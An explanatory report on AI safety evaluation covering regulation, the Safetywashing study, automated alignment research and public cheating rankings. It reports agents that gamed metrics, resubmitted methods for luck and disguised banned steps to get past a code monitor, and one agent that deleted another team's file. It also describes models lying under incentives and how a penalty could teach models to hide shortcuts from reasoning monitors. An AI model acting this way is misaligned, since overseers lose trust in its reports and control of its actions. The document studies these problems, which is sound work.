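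The part of the clause about deception is the hardest to apply, because evaluators have no reliable way to tell whether a model did badly on purpose. The Commission could more easily show that the company never looked for signs of this. Under the other quality rules too, it is probably easier to prove that a company skipped a step than that it did the step badly. Companies could respond by completing every step as a formality, without learning much about their models.

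### Making developers defend their assumptions

Giving developers the burden of proof would make the regulator's job easier. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. It argues that the law should stop development if the assumptions do not hold up or the tests reveal unacceptable danger.

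For an existing model, the developer would have to defend three assumptions: that it has considered every relevant threat, that its test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that it has adequately elicited the model's abilities. The second assumption holds only if any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the test task. For example, a test that asks for a virology protocol from memory would miss the danger from a model that can't write one but could guide an attacker through a published one.

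Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predicting the dangers of future models. One is that warning signs appear early enough for a tester to catch them. They write that nobody can currently justify this assumption rigorously.

In the dispute about five or seven attempts, this proposal would require the developer to explain in advance why five were enough for the attackers it had in mind, and the Commission could reject a weak explanation without rerunning the test. The Code contains a small part of this idea, since it requires companies to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk and to state the "underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

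The rule could stop almost all advanced development. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could now show that testers have found everything an autonomous AI can do, so a regulator that applied their standard strictly would have to halt work on any model capable enough to need such proof. Their employer, MIRI, might welcome that, but a legislature that wants AI development to continue probably wouldn't adopt the rule. A milder version could require stronger monitoring and isolation when the assumptions are weak. A company can measure how quickly it stops a model more directly than everything the model might do.

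### Rules that don't depend on capability tests

The argument for validity research is strongest when a law uses a test result to decide whether a company must do something. If the test is poor, the company can comply without making anyone safer. When the science is weak, companies can also argue against mandatory outside testing because the results would be too unreliable to justify the cost.

However, much of the AI Act works without measuring capability. The 10²⁵ threshold applies before anyone has tested the model, and a regulator can check it from training records. But the threshold is crude. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, yet they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested either raising it or taking capabilities into account, though the second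 option would again require valid tests.

Duties to report incidents and pay for harm depend less on measurement, since they apply to what has already happened. But they come too late to prevent the first disaster, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent would probably also ask whether the developer's tests were good enough.

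California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which the EU's rules may not cover because they exempt research. But SB 53 sets no standard of validity for the tests, so a company can comply by honestly describing a weak test. The public then depends on outside experts to notice the weakness.

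A regulator can also act without waiting for good measurements. The Code refers to the precautionary principle for cases where the available data are too limited to assess a risk fully. If a case is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the company broke the law. As with companies' own safety rules, more precise tests will probably improve safety less if the Commission uses these powers readily than if it waits for proof.

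The Code's "state of the art" standard could give public research on methods unusual influence. When researchers publish a better way to elicit abilities or detect deception, a signatory may have to adopt it even if it would have preferred the old method. Companies already have commercial reasons to look for better elicitation methods, so the law makes more difference where they have little commercial reason to act, such as checking whether a model is hiding what it can do.

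## The "safetywashing" study: which safety scores rise with general capability

If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can meet a demand for good scores without doing any safety work. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measured how often safety scores rise with capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. They found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general capability.

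### How the calculation works

Ren's team tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which are trained on text but not trained to act as assistants. All were open models with 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. The team ran each model on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions.

The team first rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum is a model's *capabilities score*. It captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. The team reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then used *Spearman's correlation* to compare the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation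 is +1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The table shows the calculation for four invented models, with two capability tests and three safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.8 | 35 | 50 | 80 |
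| B | 40 | 50 | −0.8 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 80 | +1.2 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 80 | 70 | +1.4 | 75 | 70 | 30 |
| Correlation with capabilities score | | | | +1 | 0 | −1 |

After rescaling, model D's results are 1.34 in maths and 0.63 in knowledge. Two capability tests that broadly agree get equal weight, so D's capabilities score is (1.34 + 0.63)/√2, or 1.4. With four models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − Σ*d*²/10, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Counting from the bottom, models A to D rank second, fourth, first and third in jailbreak resistance. The differences from their capabilities ranks are 1, 2, −2 and −1. Their squares add up to 10, so the correlation is 0.

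If a company now trains a stronger model, E, it can expect a record truthfulness score even if nobody has worked on truthfulness. E will probably also know more about weapons unless the company prevents it. But E's capability doesn't predict how well it will resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

Four models would fall into perfect order by chance once in 24 times, so a study needs many more models. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between about −0.4 and +0.4. Ren's team treats correlations below 0.4 as low, which fits that range. But eight of the team's chat models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

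### Results by area

| Area | Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | gives answers that people would like | +0.79 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | rejects common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | recognises moral considerations | +0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
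| Ethics | Sycophancy | does not echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Robustness | ANLI | copes with text chosen to fool older models | +0.82 |
| Robustness | GCG | resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | does not favour stereotypes | +0.29 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | does not fill gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Calibration | Brier score | has confidence close to the outcomes | +0.96 |
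| Calibration | RMS calibration error | has confidence that matches its accuracy | +0.20 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 |

These figures are for chat models. TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks did with each other on average (0.68). The safety scores' correlations with the computing power used in training were mostly similar.

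The main results cover 20 safety measures for language models, counting WMDP's three subjects as one. Ten have correlations with general capability above +0.4, which matches the paper's figure of "around half". But the share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Two of the ten, GPQA and QuALITY, are difficult question sets that researchers use to study whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Those experiments measure how well the supervision works, and the AI's own score was never meant to show that it is safe.

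Ren's team listed common arguments for and against working on each safety area and found that these arguments were a poor guide to how scores correlate with general capability. For example, the argument that smarter models will be harder to fool holds for ANLI but not for jailbreaks. The team suggests that scores on tests of ethical knowledge may rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour do not, but it warns against relying even on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

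The choice of calibration metric can change which model scores better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while a stronger model is right 95% of the time and always reports 100%. The weaker model is perfectly calibrated and the stronger one is overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the weaker model scores 0.24 while the stronger one scores 0.05. The stronger model scores better despite its overconfidence because the Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. RMS calibration error leaves that term out, so the weaker model scores better on it, with 0 against 0.05.

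A correlation near zero suggests that greater capability leaves a safety problem roughly unchanged, while a strongly negative one means that the problem gets worse unless somebody acts. WMDP is in effect a capability test with its sign reversed. A company can raise its WMDP score by removing dangerous knowledge from a model or by building a weaker one, but not by making the model more capable, so Ren's team does not consider the test prone to safetywashing.

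### The advice to work on what scale does not fix

Ren's team concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that do not improve as models grow, because those that do will improve in future models anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary by members of the team, adds that safety researchers may have little computing power to spare once AI automates AI research, and that they should not use it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

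The team asks anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and asks companies not to present gains on highly correlated benchmarks as safety progress. It doubts that rules about how to use a test will work. For example, BBQ includes some questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

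The advice applies to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. The summary excludes "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's virology tasks are diagnostic tests, so their scores should rise with capability if they work.

### Objections and the team's replies

A commenter on the summary, shash42, argued that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far and may reveal little about the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. Adam Khoja, a co-author who posts as adamk, agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which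 problems will persist. Khoja thought the method made most sense among models trained in similar ways.

The team's own data support shash42's point. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was −0.79 for base models but −0.31 for chat models, so training can change the relationship a great deal. Khoja hopes that future training methods will make more safety properties improve with capability. If that happens, some benchmarks will become highly correlated with capability because safety research succeeded, and the correlation shouldn't count against that research.

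Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why the team focused on correlation when safetywashing requires a score to rise a lot. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so scores of 10%, 11%, 12% and 13% can give a perfect +1. No company could advertise such small gains as a breakthrough. Khoja agreed that a benchmark like this is usually less open to safetywashing, because a method that really improved safety would stand out.

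The same limitation weakens the advice about where to work. A high correlation shows that stronger models do better on a test, but not that they will do well enough by the time it matters. Even if models cheat less as they become more capable, they might still cheat too often when a company first lets them run its research. Earlier work on cheating would then be valuable even though scale was also helping.

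Ren's team also goes beyond its evidence when it calls alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. MT-Bench and similar tests mostly measure whether people like a model's answers. Alignment theorists worry about AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, which a model could do while giving popular answers. The team itself writes that current benchmarks miss such cases. MT-Bench's high correlation with general capability is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of alignment, but it is weak evidence about whether the theorists' problem will go away.

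### Separating honesty from knowledge

Some of the same researchers soon followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), to try to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They put a model in a situation that rewards a false claim, such as writing a press statement, then ask it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believes. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

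Across 27 models, training compute correlated at +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. But the honesty score counts a model as honest when it has no consistent belief, so a model that knows little has fewer opportunities to lie. Part of the negative correlation could therefore still arise because models trained with more compute know more.

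### Replications with newer models

Desai and colleagues provide the broadest replication, comparing 56 benchmarks on models from before and after October 2024. They found that scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with each other, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception, as in the 2024 study. The main patterns held in both periods, so they were not peculiar to the models of 2024.

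Ren and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with low correlations. Scores from benchmarks that use a language model as the grader tended to correlate with one another, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure different things. Most of the capability tests had multiple-choice or exact answers, while the jailbreak tests were scored on free text. The low correlation between them may therefore come partly from the format, though format can't explain all of it, because a language model also grades MT-Bench.

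Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The standard R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. For a score based only on how often a model recognised harmless behaviour, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested. Whether R-Judge meets Ren's criterion therefore depends on the scoring rule and the choice of models.

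Wang and colleagues also made a comparison close to the one Khoja suggested, between similar models. In six organisations with at least four models each, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.26 with resisting jailbreaks. These averages are near zero, but each is based on a few models, and the correlations were positive in some organisations and negative in others.

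Other comparisons within model families disagree:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, reports that larger models were safer in all five series it compared.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares sycophancy in Google's larger Pro and smaller Flash models. Pro was more sycophantic in Gemini 2.5 but slightly less so in Gemini 3.0.

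Larger models once did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but the trend reversed as models grew further. In 2024, Ren's team thought it reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy. The reversal between Gemini generations fits this prediction, but it involves few models, and Google may simply have changed its training.

Several of the 40 benchmarks reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) give preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In some of these benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, which supports the distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that some safety properties improve with scale, some get worse and many show no clear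 trend.

### A low correlation does not make a test useful

Ren's team acknowledged that a benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be poor. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether the benchmarks with low or negative correlations predict anything important. The researchers took 11 of the chat models from the 2024 study and trained them by reinforcement learning to please simulated users. Half the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, or agreement with their political views. They then measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

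Most of the benchmarks barely predicted how much harm models learned to do. Jailbreak scores had correlations with harm between −0.09 and +0.21. Sycophancy scores predicted harm better in one setting, where a general chatbot gave advice. Models that had seemed less sycophantic became less harmful there, with a correlation of −0.87. But general capability predicted harm in that setting just as well, with a correlation of +0.90. Since more capable models had also scored worse on sycophancy, the sycophancy test may have added little information beyond general capability.

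Capability had no consistent effect. More capable models learned more harmful behaviour in the advice setting and when answering political questions, but less when acting as life coaches. Testing only one setting would have given a misleading picture of how scale affects safety.

### What rises when developers climb a safety score

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), a study of language models that plan robots' actions, finds that a model's safety rate is roughly its ability to make workable plans multiplied by its tendency to make them safe. As models grew, this tendency improved only about one-sixth as fast as planning ability, so larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked. For example, if a model goes from making workable plans for 40% of tasks to 80%, and half of its workable plans are safe in both cases,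 its safety rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The share of tasks for which it makes a workable and dangerous plan also doubles.

A developer could raise this score by teaching the model to avoid dangerous plans, which would be real progress on safety, or by making it a better planner. On other benchmarks, a model can score well by being weak or overly cautious. AgentHarm, another benchmark in Wang's study, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can do well. On R-Judge, a model that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that tried to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Desai's team found that models with better refusal scores also tended to reject more harmless requests.

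A correlation across models can't show which of these things a developer will get. A developer could raise a TruthfulQA score by training on a list of common misconceptions, without making the model any better at mathematics. To find out, researchers need to change one model and see what else changes, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes checking benchmarks this way, by altering a model's personality through its instructions and seeing whether the safety score moves while its MMLU score stays the same. If so, the benchmark is probably measuring something besides capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues did part of this when they showed that simple interventions could make existing models more honest.

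Safety benchmarks that track capability probably do little to speed up AI, since developers already have many capability tests that rank models similarly. The main harm is that safety researchers may spend years on problems that bigger models would have solved, while companies get credit for safety work they haven't done. Ren's study gives developers little help in building stronger models, so it is an example of evaluation research that favours safety. But it can reduce safetywashing only if companies change what they report, and two years after the study, many still used BBQ accuracy to measure bias.

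## Alignment tests as targets for automated research

Hill-climbing on a programming test makes models better at programming, so hill-climbing on a good test of honesty should make them more honest. In August 2026, researchers mostly from Anthropic published a large trial of this idea in which AI agents did the hill-climbing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

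### How the agents worked

The agents improved open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, working on one kind of misbehaviour at a time. In each run, four agents first read the research literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five more agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the guide and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved or rejected it. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and shared the result and the code with the other agents.

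The agents had to finish the paper before they saw any results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The rules also barred them from training on benchmark data or a larger model's output, which stopped them from copying Claude's behaviour into a small model. About three-quarters of their methods used answers that the small model wrote itself.

For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks would be used but never saw the test items. If a perfect score is 1, a method that raises a model's score from *s*₀ to *s* closes a share (*s* − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₀) of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of it. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For shares of 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average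 is 57% and the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

### Whether the models behaved better in general

Agents that try about 150 methods may find one that scores well on their benchmarks without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark from the agents. Four of the ten sets show how the hidden tests differed.

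| Misbehaviour | Benchmarks the agents tried to raise | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench, with different incentives to deceive |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | HarmBench and two sets from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with a new family of jailbreaks |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, where the model uses tools |
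| Seeking power | MACHIAVELLI and InstrumentalEval | MACHIAVELLI games the agents had not worked on |

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke the misbehaviour and an AI judge grades the conversation. Petri was the stricter test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods. On Petri, the trained models did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

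When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This is good evidence that a test's validity matters when agents optimize for it, since an agent can exploit the quirks of one test more easily than those of several tests from different sources. Claude models did the research, and another Claude model acted as both auditor and judge in Petri, so if they share a blind spot, Petri could miss the same problems the agents failed to fix.

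Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the misbehaviour. For deception they closed 85% on average over several runs.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to devise methods for the same benchmarks, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten problems. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this, and each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour.

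On deception, the agents' best attempts closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. Comparing the agents' best attempts with a human average exaggerates the difference. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The people also couldn't test their ideas and improve them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. The geometric mean may partly explain this, since an idea that helped on two benchmarks but not on a third would score zero, and its author had no chance to fix it.

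Picking the highest-scoring of many methods also favoured the agents, because the top score is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each receive a score with a typical random error of 3 points, the best will look about 8 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no measurable difference.

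### What the checks could miss

Making a model refuse everything would be an easy way to make it look safe, so the researchers also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could lower a score by 11 points or more and still pass.

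Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If training had no effect on this ability, chance would lower all ten scores only about once in 200 times, even allowing for some cases sharing an untrained model, so the loss is almost certainly real. A paired analysis of the same 200 prompts could have detected it, because a 10-point drop would be statistically significant even if the two versions of a model got different results on 40% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

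The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so that score was no longer an independent check. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

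### Research that has no good score

The agents could work quickly because a program measured whether a method had helped. Much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. The results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe.

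*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge safety research from a proposal alone. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

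With 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about 5 points, so guessing, which averages 50%, would usually score between 40% and 60%. The model was clearly worse than the experts, but it may have done little better than guessing.

Raising TASTE scores might not produce better research. The labels record what experts prefer, not which projects later succeeded, so a model trained on them might learn to write proposals that impress experts. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

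*TastyBench* tried a more objective measure, how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models predicted this badly, and the researchers suspect that it is a flawed measure of good judgement, since a fashionable paper can gather citations quickly without being right. Their example of a good project was one that accelerates AI progress. A company could use a reliable test of research judgement to automate capabilities research as well as safety research, which is a reason for caution about funding such tests.

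### Cheating, and how a penalty could hide it

When an agent achieves a good score, somebody has to check how it did so. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned step to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

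*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an automated research run at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

Cheating can also spread when agents share their work, as they did in Chen's study. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Rejection reduced the copying, but 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Checking code before an agent runs it, as Chen's monitor did, therefore doesn't fully stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still read the rejected code. But sharing is also useful. In one test on sycophancy, Chen's agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could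 read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't, though each figure comes from a single run.

Monitors often catch cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. MIRI cites a benchmark in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of their reward hacks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in Chen's study, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning. A developer might be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut.

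A model could avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The second response would make its reasoning a worse measure of its behaviour. Suppose it takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mentions 90, then takes 60 afterwards and mentions 30. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would show cheating falling by two-thirds, but the real fall would be 40%, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have tripled, from 10 to 30.

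Evaluation research can provide measures that don't depend on a model being open about its behavior. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploitable flaws in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, but it counts only cheating that uses the planted flaws.

### Whether a public ranking makes developers compete on safety

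A published safety score could also influence which improvements companies fund. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, one of which ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank the three models that cheated least, but it clearly separates them from Grok and Gemini.

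InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter's hope for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. The tracker is too new to have changed any of the models it ranks. The models' results also suggest that companies were already reducing cheating without it. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash models are smaller. Companies have commercial reasons to reduce cheating, since customers don't want agents that fake their work.

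Falling cheating rates alone will not show that the ranking helped. The evidence would be stronger if low-ranked companies improved faster after December 2026 than before, and faster than on safety problems that nobody ranks. Internal documents might also show that a company changed its training because of its rank. The gains would also have to appear in other tests. UK AISI, Britain's AI security institute, measures cheating separately, using an AI monitor that reads everything an agent thinks and does during a test. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. If a company improved on Gray Swan's test but not on this one, it might have taught its models to handle the kind of scenario that Gray Swan uses.

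Companies may also respond by advertising only the rankings that favor them. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in data, so Google could promote that result and ignore the one on cheating. Gray Swan has a conflict of interest too, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

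### What better tests are worth when AI does the searching

At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the computing power for training. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. Searching for methods is becoming cheap, which makes the quality of the test more important.

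To see why, suppose methods vary in how much they improve a model's honesty, and the test adds random errors to their scores. A developer tries several methods and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how much better than average the chosen method really is, in standard deviations of true quality, if both true quality and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality | Best of 5 methods | Best of 150 methods |
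|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The better test adds about 0.2 when a person tries five methods and 0.5 when agents try 150, so improving the test helps more than twice as much when agents do the searching. The model also overstates how well bad tests work, because it assumes that errors are random. If a test has a flaw that agents can exploit, they are more likely to find it in a longer search, and the winning method may then improve honesty less than the best of five would have.

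Researchers currently do little checking of the tests compared with the amount of searching. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its items and 25 of a model's answers by hand. If 5% of the items had wrong labels, a sample of 25 would miss all of them 28% of the time.

Cheap automated research can target capability tests as well as alignment tests. Anthropic has released the software that runs its automated researchers, and a developer could replace the honesty benchmarks with programming ones. Chen and colleagues expect automated research to be harder for alignment, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If so, cheap automated research will speed up capabilities more than safety unless somebody builds valid tests for the failures that take days to appear.

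Failures that nobody has seen before have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that models can't easily recognise as a test. Developers would learn little new about capabilities from it, and agents could immediately use it to look for a fix.

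## What safety funders have paid for and how they could choose

Companies pay for tests that improve their products. Philanthropists and governments pay for many of the others, and the terms of their funding affect whether outsiders can trust a test and who can practise on it.

### The 2025 call for better capability evaluations

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better ways to measure what AI can do. Its main reason was the spread of *if-then commitments*, which are promises by developers that take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. Someone has to notice when that happens, and Open Philanthropy thought testing was not mature enough for that. Existing benchmarks were too easy or had too little to do with catastrophic risks. Researchers could not predict how much a model would gain from new tools or further training, and outside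 testers had too little access to models.

Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. It accepted new benchmarks only if they tested agents. It wanted tests of AI research, hacking, mastering unfamiliar competitive environments, and abilities that could undermine human oversight, such as scheming and persuasion. Anyone who wanted to test another ability had to explain how it could lead to a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of hacking to tests of general programming, and liked tests of the hardest steps in a cyberattack even more. The tasks had to be difficult enough for a high score to be strong evidence of danger, which probably meant they would take a world-class expert days.

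The call also covered research on methods. One suggestion was a bounty for outsiders who get a higher score from a model than its developer reported. A winning entry would show directly that the developer had underestimated the model, but it would also reveal a way to make the model more capable. Another topic was whether a developer could secretly train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test. A third area was access, including techniques that would let outsiders test a model without seeing how it was built and without the developer seeing the test.

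Open Philanthropy asked for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". Yet it preferred finely graded scores to a simple pass or fail, and tasks that give an agent feedback as it works. These features help evaluators see gradual progress, but they also make a test easier to train on with reinforcement learning, as Wei's list of what makes a task easy to verify suggests. Open Philanthropy did ask researchers to keep representative test items private.

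Coefficient Giving has since closed the call. The record of the earlier call, from 2023, is clearer. Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants through that call, which excluded tests of a model's values or its resistance to jailbreaks. British and American government institutes used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The benchmarks therefore reached their intended users, but this doesn't show that either institute's results changed a decision.

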